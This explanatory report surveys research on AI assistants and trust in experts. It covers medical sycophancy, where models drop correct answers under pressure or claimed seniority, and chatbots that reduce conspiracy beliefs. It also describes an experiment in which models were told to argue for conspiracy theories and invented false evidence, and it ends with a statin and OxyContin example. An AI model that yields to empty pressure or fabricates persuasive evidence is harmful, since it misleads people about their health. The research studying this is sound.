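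Only 2% of replies openly disagreed with the user, and only 12% named a source. So if a man objects to what an assistant has told him about laetrile, it will probably say his concern is understandable and then repeat its conclusion with some reasoning, but without naming the trial. That gives him little he can check, and he might easily mistake the sympathy for a concession. How such replies affect people is a separate question.

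Newer models did not always keep their claims more often than older ones. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies and an old 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 40%, but Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, kept its claims at least 24 percentage points less often than average. The figures for softening and dropping are rough because a language model sorted the replies. Its labels matched a human's on only 71% of replies, while two humans' labels matched on 69%.

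In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured one form of sycophancy, giving in to a false medical claim. They paired each of 500 medical questions with a false claim that a doctor had checked, then ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models gave in 2.5% of the time when the user's first message contained the false claim, and 7.0% of the time when the user raised it only after the model had answered correctly.

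In these later challenges, users who claimed to be physicians succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 8% for medical students, 6% for nurses and 5% for laypeople. A model that tracked expertise would be unlikely to defer more to a student than to a nurse. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions lowered the success rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%, so an assistant given a good source may still abandon it.

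Citing invented guidelines in a first message raised the rate at which models gave in from 2.0% to 3.1%, but citing them after the model had answered lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7%. The models' written reasoning suggests this is because they examined the fake evidence more closely once they had an answer to compare it with. When they were merely contradicted, they had no evidence to examine and tended to doubt their own answer instead. The pattern did not hold for every model, since a single fake article made Qwen2.5-72B more likely to give in after it had answered.

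The rates ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-120B also judged every reply, including its own, though its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. Ping and colleagues tested no commercial assistants and no models newer than 2025.

### Pressure from a senior doctor

A user who fails once can try again. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, put models under pressure for three rounds after they had answered medical exam questions correctly. They used 800 questions and applied one kind of pressure at a time. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, did as follows:

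| Pressure | Correct answers that GPT-4o had given up by round three |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16% |
| Warnings that a different answer would be safer | 58% |
| Plausible but mistaken medical arguments | 63% |
| Insistence by a "Chief of Medicine" | 96% |

Models gave in more often to the chief's rank than to argument, although the chief offered no new evidence. Across all four kinds of pressure, GPT-4o kept 42% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4 kept 63%. Llama-3.1-8B kept fewer than 2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 each kept more than 85%. Knowing more medicine did not make a model firmer, since GPT-4o had the best score before the pressure began. The newest of the nine models, DeepSeek-V3.2, dates from late 2025, so GPT-4o's large drop is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how today's assistants behave.

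When Xiao and colleagues trained a model to hold firm, it almost stopped yielding to pressure but also became harder to correct. They compared their method with two earlier ones by applying pressure without evidence on questions the model had got right and presenting valid medical evidence on questions it had got wrong. The rate at which a model accepts valid corrections, divided by the rate at which it yields to pressure without evidence, shows how informative its changes of mind are.

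| Training method | Accepts a valid correction | Yields to empty pressure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuET-PD | 98% | 89% | 1.1 |
| PBT | 78% | 39% | 2.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues' method | 60% | 0.2% | about 370 |

The first model agrees with nearly everyone, so when it changes its answer, the user learns almost nothing about who was right. The third changes its answer almost only for good reasons, but it rejects 40% of the valid corrections. An assistant like this would have kept defending the acid theory of ulcers to someone who showed it Marshall's results. The ratio of 370 is also inflated, because the training used the same kinds of pressure as the test. When models trained this way faced a different kind of misinformation on general-knowledge questions, they kept 63% to 86% of their correct answers.

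### Falling behind when guidelines change

A model can also be wrong because experts have changed their recommendations. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. A change might add a treatment, raise a dose, or extend screening to younger patients. In an October paper, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked what clinicians should now do.

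| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model Zeng and colleagues tested, and it still left out or distorted part of the change in advice in more than a fifth of its answers. The errors seldom involved repeating the old advice. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often it dropped a condition, stated the recommendation too strongly or too weakly, or described the wrong group of patients. Telling it to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers with outdated content to 4.3%, but did not noticeably increase the share of complete answers.

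Some of these omissions are harmless. Two clinicians read 300 of Qwen's answers, in a sample that overrepresented certain kinds of cases. They judged 144 answers incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Models were more likely to keep outdated content when a guideline changed the strength of a recommendation than when it added something new. This is a problem when reporting an expert body's views, because "doctors should offer this" and "doctors may consider this" can lead a patient to different decisions.

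One limit of the study is that GPT-5 extracted the changes, checked them and graded the answers, although the clinicians found an even wider gap between recognising a change and including all of it. Another is that Zeng and colleagues gave the models the right guideline. In ordinary use, an assistant has to find the guideline first and notice if the newest version is worse than the one it replaced, as with the CDC's page on autism.

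### Accuracy on disputed health topics

In the best-known test of chatbots on disputed health topics, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each in February 2025 and published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. HealthDay (2026) reports that 49.6% of the answers were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest and can't be taken as a description of current assistants.

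The questions were also meant to draw out bad answers. One was how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes that there are some. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers were to open-ended questions. Models of that period tended to accept a user's assumptions. *When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study of illogical medical requests, found that models initially complied with up to 100% of them.

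Two of Tiller's results may hold true for longer than his totals. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. None produced a fully accurate reference list, so a reader checking an answer would often have looked for papers that did not exist.

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a more recent and much smaller test, run in October 2026 by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT strongly recommended the vaccine, explained what its ingredients were for, and replied that the best evidence shows it does not cause autism. It also cited the CDC for the two-dose schedule. ChatGPT therefore used the CDC's sound advice without repeating the agency's new position on autism, which is roughly what the CDC case requires.

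The testers then asked for help refusing the vaccine. When they asked what to tell a doctor, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence on each concern. When they asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks, it said it would separate real adverse effects from contradicted or retracted findings, but then listed no papers. Omitting them was a mistake, even though it favored the vaccine. The vaccine does have rare side effects, including febrile seizures, which ChatGPT mentioned in another answer. A parent who already suspects that the authorities hide the risks would take the omission as confirmation.

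Ross calls the test informal and does not name the version of ChatGPT. The test cannot show how often ChatGPT answers this well, or whether it would maintain its position against a user who claimed to be a paediatrician.

### Evidence, labels or the user?

Models' familiarity with a dispute probably explains much of the difference between these results. Their training data includes many rebuttals of the claim that vaccines cause autism, and they seldom accept it from a stranger on Reddit. They have less to counter the professional style of a discharge note when a researcher inserted the claim last year and the training data contains no rebuttal of it. No experiment here tests this explanation directly, but it fits the low acceptance of Reddit myths, the good results on vaccines and cancer, and the finding by Ping and colleagues that sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between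 models.

If the explanation is right, models follow the evidence mainly where people have already debated the matter in public. On less familiar topics they rely on labels, particularly if the source has professional standing and the prompt gives them no way to check it. They defer to the user most when the user objects after they have answered, claims seniority and persists. A claim of seniority combines the two pressures by presenting the user as the expert, and it led GPT-4o to abandon nearly all of its correct answers.

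Newer and larger models mostly do better, though Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception among recent models. A good result also may not last. America.gov's chatbot, for example, changed its behaviour within a day of its launch.

Autism is an easy test for an assistant because medical societies objected within days of the CDC's change. An official body could make its next mistake on a subject that few people follow, where its label would be most misleading and models would have the fewest rebuttals to draw on. Grok-3 moved three to five points when the WHO cited a non-existent trial, which suggests that some models would accept such a mistake. None of these studies gave a current model a real but incorrect official page on an obscure subject and let it search for the underlying studies.

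## What do conversations with AI do to people's trust?

An accurate answer does little good if the person who asked doesn't believe it. Psychologists long thought that conspiracy beliefs met psychological needs, and so doubted that evidence could change them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this by having believers argue with GPT-4 Turbo. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model summarized the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model, which had been given the participant's reasons and told to change their mind, then talked with them for three rounds, lasting about eight minutes in all. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

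Confidence fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers asked these participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant change. Even if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

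Those figures come from the paper as first published, and in June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September the researchers posted a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the paper. The fall of about 20% in belief survived the correction, though the exact figures may shift a little. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

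The conversations worked better on people who already trusted institutions and generative AI. This matters for expert bodies because the conversations worked least well on the people whose distrust is the problem. Even among participants with minimal trust in AI, however, the estimated falls ranged from about 7 to 14 points.

### What does the persuading?

A chatbot might change minds because of its facts, its friendliness, the back-and-forth of conversation or its apparent neutrality. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed these factors one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers and GPT-4.

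| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| No facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version, the model still told people the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and an unrelated chat lowered it by 1.4. A single written message tailored to the participant's theory had about 79% of the standard conversation's effect, so most of the effect doesn't require a conversation.

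The "no facts" instruction removed evidence, argument and citations together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered. Each variant in the first experiment also had only about 130 to 160 participants, enough to detect a loss of more than half the effect but not a smaller one, so tone may well matter somewhat.

The researchers also rated the model's first message. Belief fell further when the message rebutted the participant's claims with facts, and when it cited credible sources and expert consensus. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no detectable difference. These are correlations, but mentioning experts apparently didn't antagonize conspiracy believers, as one might have expected. It is therefore more unfortunate that the models Alnasser and colleagues tested seldom named a source when users objected.

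An assistant can correct a false belief better by arguing against it than by only relaying the official verdict. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested conversations about the 2020 election on 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud. One version tailored its arguments to the facts of the participant's claim and another to the participant's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim, compared with an unrelated chat and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and the two versions did not differ significantly.

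*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about events such as the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, even though the model had no large body of corrective evidence to draw on yet. It also reports weaker evidence that people who had one of these conversations were less receptive to theories about the second attempt on his life.

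This is impressive, but it should worry developers, because early in an event the official account may also be wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization said that COVID-19 was not airborne. An assistant that had argued this well for that claim would have talked people out of a true belief.

### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people give way because they think a machine is impartial, which would be a form of deference and have little to do with evidence. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief fell by about the same amount either way, and a more human tone made no difference. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points, and other beliefs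 that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, by about 5.

The result was different for health. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 British and American participants with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, and had most of them discuss a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so deference to medical authority doesn't explain the larger drop. Participants rated the "human" as more neutral and less threatening, although it was the same model with the same instructions.

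The gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers dropped 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and had no reason to drop similar people from the AI group. Those who remained may have been more willing to believe what they were told. They resembled the excluded people in age, education and initial belief, but none of these traits is a measure of credulity.

Neither experiment showed any sign that the AI label made messages more persuasive, and on health it may have made them less so. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people were responding to what the model wrote, and that a human with the same facts at hand could be just as persuasive. But few humans have those facts at hand. For example, a doctor who knows the vaccine trials thoroughly may never have heard the claim about them that her patient read last night.

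### The same method strengthens false beliefs

Facts persuade people, but during a conversation, listeners usually can't tell a fact from something that sounds like one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told a model to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

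| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the truth had no advantage on average, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The last three models were explicitly allowed to invent evidence, and they did. When they argued for a theory, the share of false claims ranged from 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 had the same permission but mostly did not use it. It usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in that theory fell by 14 points.

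Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced how much it misled people by about two-thirds, and it still corrected false beliefs about as well as before. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model gathered accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded people, by choosing true facts that seemed to support the theory and leaving out the context, much as the CDC's rewritten page on autism did. Fact-checking an assistant's sentences one by one would not catch this kind of misleading argument.

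The effect on trust is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that people will learn on their own which assistants to believe. Participants rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. Their trust rose by 0.37 points if the model had argued against the theory and by 0.52 if it had argued for it. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, participants also thought that the misleading model had better arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and they judged the two models about equally unbiased. An obvious explanation is that people had picked theories they found half credible, so the misleading model was also the one that agreed with them.

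A second conversation that admitted the deception and corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. Honest arguments shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% for misleading ones. When participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations arguing against a theory had made them much less willing to spread it, while conversations arguing for it had made them only slightly more willing, if at all. But the correction came immediately, from the people who had arranged the deception, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never get one.

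### Chatbots against a good leaflet

Most of these experiments compare a chatbot with an irrelevant chat. A health agency deciding how to spend its money would rather know whether the chatbot beats what it already has. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of that comparison, led from the University of Pennsylvania. HPV is a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. The trial included 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure. On average, they put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

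Some parents received nothing. Others spent at least three minutes either reading their own government's material on the vaccine or talking to GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

| | Effect on intention straight afterwards, in standard deviations | Effect after 45 days | Parents who gave no answer straight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 10% |
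| Government material | 0.53 | A modest effect remained | 13% |
| GPT-4o, usual style | 0.48 | None | 19% |
| GPT-4o, short and conversational | 0.33 | None | 19% |

The chatbots did no better than the written material at first, and their effect had disappeared by 45 days. None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. More people also dropped out of the chatbot groups, many of them after opening the survey but before finishing the conversation. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which is standard practice, but the parents who left may be the ones who dislike being argued with.

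The effect lasted two months for conspiracy theories but faded here, perhaps partly because the conversations were shorter. The outcome was also different. A parent may accept every fact about the vaccine and still put off the appointment, whereas someone who learns why a flag on the moon seemed to wave doesn't have to act on it.

Parents in the trial had to keep the leaflets on screen for three minutes, and 98% said they had read them carefully. Few parents would do this at home, so the trial favored the leaflets. It also took place in spring 2025, when Americans trusted the CDC more than they do now and the agency had not yet changed its page on autism. Even so, the result fits the finding that one tailored message has most of the effect of a conversation. Much of the effect people credit to chatbots may come from reading a clear explanation.

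### Frequent users and vaccine myths

In KFF's June 2026 poll, people who often used chatbots for health advice were more likely to believe myths about vaccines. We would expect the opposite if conversations with AI corrected false beliefs.

A poll like this cannot show that the chatbots were responsible, because people choose how often to use them. Suppose that 20% of adults distrust doctors, and that half of this group often ask chatbots about their health, compared with 20% of other adults. Suppose also that 40% of the distrustful group believe some vaccine myth, compared with 10% of other adults. Even if chatbots have no effect on anyone's beliefs, about 22% of frequent users will believe the myth, compared with only 14% of other people. Chatbots could even be reducing belief in the myth. If they had talked a quarter of the frequent users who believed it out of it, 16% of frequent users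 would still believe it, which is more than among other people.

Adjusting the comparison for age, education or party removes this problem only to the extent that those things correlate with distrust of doctors. Adjusting for distrust itself would be better, but a pollster who measures it today can't tell whether it began before or after people started using the chatbot. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help, and so would an experiment that gave only some people access to the chatbot.

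The poll could still reflect real harm. In the experiments where a model corrected false beliefs, researchers had told it to. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, and it may validate a worried parent's objection or give way when she persists. Results from conspiracy believers who argued with a model for eight minutes may also have little bearing on a parent who asks leading questions every evening for a year.

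### Is trust moving from people to machines?

The invented figures were based on the assumption that people who distrust doctors turn to chatbots. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) calls this "deferred trust" and reports some evidence for it. The researchers described 30 situations to 55 students at a Colombian university and asked whom they would consult in each: a chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students chose adults 35% of the time and chatbots 28%. Students who said they trusted adults, peers and priests less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

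This is weak evidence for such a broad idea. The students preferred chatbots mainly for factual questions, and one of the situations was finding out when someone invented the light bulb. People can ask a chatbot that without having lost faith in priests. The list included no doctor, scientist or public body, so the study can't show that people who give up on institutions turn to AI. Fifty-five people is also a very small sample for the machine-learning models the researchers used to predict the choices.

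The 2024 conspiracy experiments give some reason to doubt that people who lose trust in institutions generally transfer it to AI. The chatbot persuaded these people less than it persuaded others, though one might expect it to persuade them more if they had transferred their trust. Some people may distrust doctors, agencies and chatbots alike, as parts of one establishment.

Direct comparisons don't settle whether people trust AI advisers more than human ones, because the answer depends on who the human is. Boissin and colleagues found no difference between an "AI" and an "expert", but they mention another experiment in which corrections of false claims persuaded people more when they seemed to come from a human expert. Ballot and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust medical advice less when it is labelled as AI. In contrast, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are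 Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%. However, the human advisers were other participants helping with a physics puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would prefer a chatbot to an oncologist.

### Seeming neutral

An assistant could try to win over people who distrust experts by not sounding like an expert. Chatbots that present several viewpoints seem to win the trust of people who believe conspiracy theories. This may be because these chatbots seem neutral, since participants in the COVID-19 experiment who saw their partner as more neutral also changed their minds more. But participants rated their partner's neutrality after the conversation, so they may have thought it neutral because it had convinced them.

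The reverse also holds. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when people came to see a model as politically biased, they found it less persuasive and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in AI chatbots also fell, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation. Anyone who wants to protect a false belief can therefore say that an assistant works for the other side, as the man's friend said of the health agency.

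Trust won by presenting several viewpoints is worth having only if the person ends up better informed. False balance may please a believer because it suggests that a settled question is still open. *Just the Facts* suggests that AI doesn't need to make this concession. Believers changed their minds about as much even when they knew that the AI would argue against them or thought of the exchange as a debate. A useful study would compare a chatbot that presents several viewpoints with one that gives the evidence plainly. It would measure both how much believers trust each one and how accurate their beliefs are afterwards, since the more trusted chatbot might leave them less well informed.

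*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a tool for checking its answers made them more sceptical. That helps when an answer is wrong, but people who become equally sceptical of correct answers end up distrusting information they should trust.

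### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues came closer than most to testing whether people's trust is warranted. In their first experiments, participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. For the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people.

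| | Always right before | Always wrong before | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion | 67% | 21% | 46 points |
| Participants never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% | −10 points |

People quickly learned whom to trust when they got feedback, but without it they could not tell a perfect adviser from a useless one. The useless adviser's small advantage is probably noise. Trust started high and fell only when people saw mistakes, rather than building up as a good assistant proved itself, so participants gave the assistant roughly the default right to be believed that Burge gives to human speakers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

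Feedback can also lead people to trust false answers. In the first experiment, people whose assistant had been right four times in a row moved about 46 points towards its answer on the fifth question, even when that answer was false. Only 24 people were in that position, so the number is rough, but the pattern is what one would expect. A good record leads people to trust an assistant, and whoever controls it later can exploit that trust, much as a political appointee can exploit people's trust in an agency.

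The experiment supports Goldman's high opinion of track records, but only where people find out whether the advice was right. With health advice, they often don't. A parent who refuses a measles vaccine will usually see her child stay well because most other children are vaccinated, and she may conclude that whoever advised her to refuse was right.

Nearly all the other studies measure a belief, an intention or an amount of trust. Few check whether people came to trust reliable sources more and unreliable ones less. A fall in belief is an improvement when the theory is false, but the 2024 conversations also lowered belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, by about 3 points on average. Some of that may be better judgement, and some may be a general feeling that officials don't do such things. Either would improve a person's score on a list of false theories, but someone with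 the general feeling would also have dismissed Peter Buxtun when he told the press about the Tuskegee syphilis study.

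## How should an assistant answer someone who doubts an expert body?

People who doubt an expert body usually have a reason, and it is often partly true. If an assistant addresses only the disputed claim, the person will still have that reason and will apply it to the body's next statement. Researchers have tested several of the six steps below, though mostly in doctors' conversations and written messages rather than with AI assistants.

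1. Find out whether the person doubts a claim, a recommendation or the institution.
2. Grant the criticisms that are true.
3. Say how far those criticisms reach.
4. Give evidence for the claim that does not pass through the doubted body.
5. State how confident the answer is, and what would change it.
6. Leave the decision with the person.

Someone who writes "I don't trust the FDA on statins" may think that the drugs don't work, that doctors prescribe them to too many healthy people, or that the agency lies. Trial results address the first complaint but do much less to address the other two. FrameWorks Institute's *Making Trustworthy Health Information Land*, a short guide for health communicators, recommends diagnosing a doubt before replying to it. Its three diagnoses are a false fact, a fake debate and a fear campaign. All three assume that the doubter is wrong, so an assistant that relied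 on them would have no category for a sound complaint.

An assistant that denies a true criticism gives the person a good reason to distrust the assistant too. But if it admits the criticism without explaining its limits, the person may assume that the criticism applies to everything. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion experiments suggests that the assistant should both admit the criticism and explain its limits. Messages that raised an opposing argument and answered it were usually more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that raised one and left it unanswered were less persuasive.

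FrameWorks also warns that refuting a false claim repeats it, and that people may then believe it because it is familiar. The evidence for this is weak. In a 2017 experiment by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim. In a conversation, the user has already raised the claim, so an assistant may as well repeat it and explain what is wrong with it.

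Independent evidence matters because a person who thinks an agency is corrupt learns almost nothing from its assurances. It also helps to show how scientists reached a conclusion because, according to FrameWorks, people who can follow the logic "don't need to rely on trust alone." They still have to trust whoever ran the trial, but not the agency.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that putting a numerical range around an estimate reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while a vague verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it more. This may reassure developers who worry that an assistant will lose credibility by admitting uncertainty. If the assistant also says what would change its answer, the person can notice later when the answer has gone out of date.

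There is evidence against the last step, leaving the decision to the person. Douglas Opel and colleagues filmed 111 conversations about vaccines between American doctors and parents, and reported in 2013 that 83% of parents resisted when the doctor asked what they wanted to do, compared with 26% when the doctor announced which shots were due. The doctors may have asked mainly the parents they expected to object, but an open question could plausibly invite refusals. An assistant should accept that risk because the person has to live with the result. It can let a user decide whether to take a statin while still treating whether statins prevent heart attacks as a matter of fact.

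### Statins and the OxyContin label

For example, a doctor might offer a statin, a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol, to a 72-year-old woman with no history of heart disease. She tells an assistant that she doesn't believe the evidence because the FDA endorses it, and the FDA also approved a label suggesting that OxyContin was less likely to be abused.

She is right about the label. According to the FDA's timeline, the agency expected less abuse because the tablet released its opioid slowly, without an immediate rush, and because doctors had used a slow-release morphine since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. That was reasonable, but it was a guess. Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017) traces the sentence through court documents. It was missing from a December 1994 draft of the label but appeared in a draft that the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma,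 returned to the FDA in August 1995. Purdue says the agency suggested it, and Curtis Wright, the FDA's lead reviewer, testified that he could not remember who wrote it. The FDA removed the sentence in July 2001 and added a boxed warning about the drug's most serious risks. In 2007 Purdue admitted marketing OxyContin as less addictive "with the intent to defraud and mislead".

Purdue Pharma and its critics disagree about how good the rest of the evidence was. The psychiatrist Andrew Kolodny argues in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis* (2020) that the FDA normally wants at least two controlled trials showing that a drug works, but accepted one for OxyContin, which lasted two weeks and involved patients with osteoarthritis. Purdue Pharma (2019) counts 24 studies, including six well-controlled clinical trials, though 14 of the 24 only measured how the body handles the drug. Neither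 source is neutral, since Purdue made the drug and Kolodny has served as an expert witness for states and counties suing opioid companies. But for the woman's complaint, the important point is that a Purdue executive testified that he knew of no study comparing OxyContin's potential for abuse with that of ordinary oxycodone.

An assistant would be wrong to tell her that this was one bad label. Kolodny reports that the other principal reviewer, like Wright, went on to join Purdue, and cites a 2018 investigation that found 11 of 16 FDA medical reviewers had gone to work for companies whose products they had regulated. Her complaint therefore gives her some reason to discount the FDA's word on any profitable drug, including a statin, but no reason to discount a trial that the FDA did not run and drug companies did not pay for.

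There is now a trial like that for people her age, called STAREE. In it, 9,971 Australians aged 70 or over received either atorvastatin or a placebo. None had known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. Over a median of 5.9 years, 6.0% of the statin group had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or a stroke, compared with 8.3% of the placebo group, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2026). About 43 people would have to take the drug for six years for one to avoid an event. There was no significant difference in how many people died or developed dementia or a lasting physical disability (12.8% against 13.6%). Monash University's *STAREE* page states that public research grants paid for the trial and that no drug company funded it.

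Genetic studies support the same conclusion. Some people inherit variants that keep their LDL cholesterol low from birth, and drug companies have no influence over who inherits them. *From Phenotype to Genotype and Beyond* describes a 2012 analysis of 312,321 people in which each 1 mmol/L of lifelong reduction in LDL was associated with a 54.5% lower risk of coronary heart disease. This is good evidence that lower LDL protects the heart, but it can't show that a pill is safe for someone who starts it at 72.

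Drug companies paid for most of the other trials. In *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, Naci, Dias and Ades (2014) examined 183 statin trials, 146 of them sponsored by companies, and found that sponsored and unsponsored trials reported similar reductions in LDL. The average difference was under 2 mg/dL, although the data were also consistent with a difference of about 11 mg/dL in one direction or 8 in the other. This is reassuring about cholesterol, which a laboratory measures, but a sponsor would have more room to bias the reporting of side effects.

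The best evidence on side effects only partly avoids this problem. *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 placebo-controlled trials with 123,940 participants and was funded by charities and public funders. It found no good evidence for 62 of 66 side effects listed on statin labels, including memory loss, depression and poor sleep. Statins do raise the risk of diabetes, cause abnormal liver tests in a few people, and cause mild muscle symptoms in about 1% of users, mostly in the first year. However, drug companies supplied some of the data, and the researchers agreed not to release individual patients' records to anyone else. A sceptic therefore can't redo the analysis, and an assistant should say so if she asks.

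| Reply | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Dismissive | "The FDA is one of the most respected regulators in the world, and statins are safe and effective. Please don't let misinformation put your health at risk. Follow your doctor's advice." |
| Sycophantic | "You're right to be suspicious. The FDA got OxyContin badly wrong, and drug companies paid for most of the statin trials too. Nobody knows your body better than you do, so trust your instincts." |
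| Better | "You're right about OxyContin: the FDA approved that wording although nobody had tested it. That's a fair reason not to take its word on statins, but you don't have to. Drug companies funded most statin trials, so I'd start with an Australian one that took no money from them. It followed nearly 10,000 people over 70 without heart disease for about six years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events happened to 6.0% of those on a statin and 8.3% of those on a dummy pill. There was no clear difference in deaths, dementia and disability taken together. I'm confident about the first result and less sure about the second, which a large American trial in over-75s may settle. Whether that benefit is worth a daily pill is up to you, and your doctor can estimate your own risk." |

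The sycophantic reply is harder to catch than the dismissive one because its statements about OxyContin and the funding are true, but it leaves out every reason to think statins work. The better reply omits the genetic evidence, which would be worth adding if she said she didn't trust any drug trial. It also omits the larger benefit, about 5 events prevented per 100 people over five years, that Reith and colleagues give for people at increased risk who have not yet had a heart attack or stroke. That figure would make the drug sound more than twice as useful to her as STAREE suggests. The American trial is PREVENTABLE, which is enrolling up to 20,000 people aged 75 and over, according to ConsultantLive's *STAREE*.

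### Bite marks and the certified expert

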